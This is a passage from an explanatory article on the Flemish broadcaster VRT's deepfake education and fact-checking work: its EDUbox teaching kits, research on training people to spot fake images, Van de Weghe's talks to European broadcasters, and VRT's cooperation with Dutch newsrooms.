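Laurence Van Elegem ends the nexxworks article by advising readers to be especially careful with anything that reflects exactly what they have been thinking all along. This is a better rule than general distrust because it directs readers' suspicion at the clips they would otherwise accept out of confirmation bias.

### Teaching it in schools

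Van de Weghe agreed that schools could help by teaching critical thinking, and thought it crucial that pupils learn about both the good and bad sides of AI. According to nexxworks, this was one reason VRT developed its EDUbox on AI. The box has changed a good deal since 2019. *EDUbox AI*, a notice from the Flemish-Dutch anti-disinformation network BENEDMO, says the box now covers deepfakes, biased algorithms, privacy and copyright, and has pupils experiment with generative AI.

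The best figures on its use come from the Flemish parliament, where Vandromme (2024), in *EDUbox VRT*, asked the media minister how many schools and pupils the boxes reached. The minister passed on VRT's answer. There would be 32 boxes on different subjects by the end of 2024. VRT updated the fake-news box to cover deepfakes in May 2023, and the AI box to cover generative AI that November. The AI box's interactive website had 1,787 visitors in the 2022–23 school year and 5,151 visits in 2023–24. The fake-news box seems to have grown even faster, from 2,298 to 10,865, but the second total includes 2,298 again, so VRT may have counted the earlier visitors twice.

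VRT can't say how many pupils this represents, because classes use the boxes in groups. It estimates that a popular box reaches 20,000 to 40,000 young people. In a 2023–24 survey, 188 teachers gave the boxes they had used an average of 4.01 out of 5, and 89 per cent agreed that the boxes helped pupils understand what was happening in the world. Teachers who like a product are probably more willing to fill in a survey about it, and nobody tested whether the pupils could spot a deepfake.

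Research on similar teaching is moderately encouraging. According to Paraschivoiu, a 2026 study found that people detected more fake images after reading about typical errors, such as garbled lettering or impossible anatomy, and that example pictures also helped. But the effect of such training fades fairly quickly, and generators make fewer of these errors each year. In one 2022 study, people recognised AI-generated faces only 48 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Paraschivoiu thinks critical thinking and habits such as looking for a picture's original source last longer. She works for a company that makes a game about disinformation, so she has an interest in training that works, but her advice makes sense. Searching for the source also exposes old photographs with false captions, which contain no visual errors.

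### What he told broadcasters, and what VRT does now

On 28 January 2020 Van de Weghe presented these ideas at the European Broadcasting Union's technology seminar. The programme, EBU's *PTS2020 speakers bios* (2020), expands the "opportunity" in his title to one "for trust in PSM" (public service media). The opportunity was evidently for broadcasters to become more valuable to audiences who no longer knew what to believe. The programme also credits him with starting a "Deepfakes Research Team" at Stanford. It names no members, and it is unclear whether the students behind Sherlock AI were on the team.

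The EBU (2020) summarised his talk at the seminar but warned readers to check with speakers before quoting them. He reportedly counted 18,000 deepfake videos in circulation and acknowledged that few were high-profile political ones. He wanted public broadcasters to prepare for deepfakes and "inoculate society against them". In media education, inoculation means showing people weakened examples of a manipulation technique so that they recognise it later, which is much more specific than telling them to distrust everything.

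He also argued that technology platforms should make tools for detecting deepfakes as accessible as tools for creating them. This is hard to reconcile with his view that people won't use detection tools. A public detector also lets fakers keep adjusting a video until it passes. Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, said the company would not use the software that won its contest partly because people might work out how to trick it.

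Two months later Van de Weghe led an online workshop for broadcasters, researchers and news agencies, with 13 short presentations. EBU's *Fake News and Deepfakes Micro-workshop* (2020) records that the participants wanted training in editorial and technical skills, a shared collection of tools, and agreed ways to test them. The training is close to the newsroom material that Béchard had described as the Stanford project's goal. Agreed tests would have been just as useful, and in 2026 researchers still lack a common benchmark for detectors, according to Paraschivoiu.

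VRT has published fact-checks since 2020, now under the name VRT NWS Check. Its journalists verify images partly through open-source investigation, using material anyone can find, such as maps and earlier photographs. They explain their methods in videos on Instagram and TikTok, and people can ask them whether something is real. According to the seminar programme, Van de Weghe was developing an AI strategy for VRT's newsroom in early 2020, but this doesn't mean the fact-checking was his work.

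VRT also shares investigations with Dutch journalists through BENEDMO, because the same misleading videos circulate on both sides of the border. In VRT's *BENEDMO brengt Vlaamse en Nederlandse redacties samen tegen desinformatie*, Luc van Bakel, who heads its investigations and fact-checking, says it makes no sense for VRT to examine a photo or video that the Dutch programme Pointer is already examining. The newsrooms divide the work, agree on when to publish and each report the findings to their own audience.
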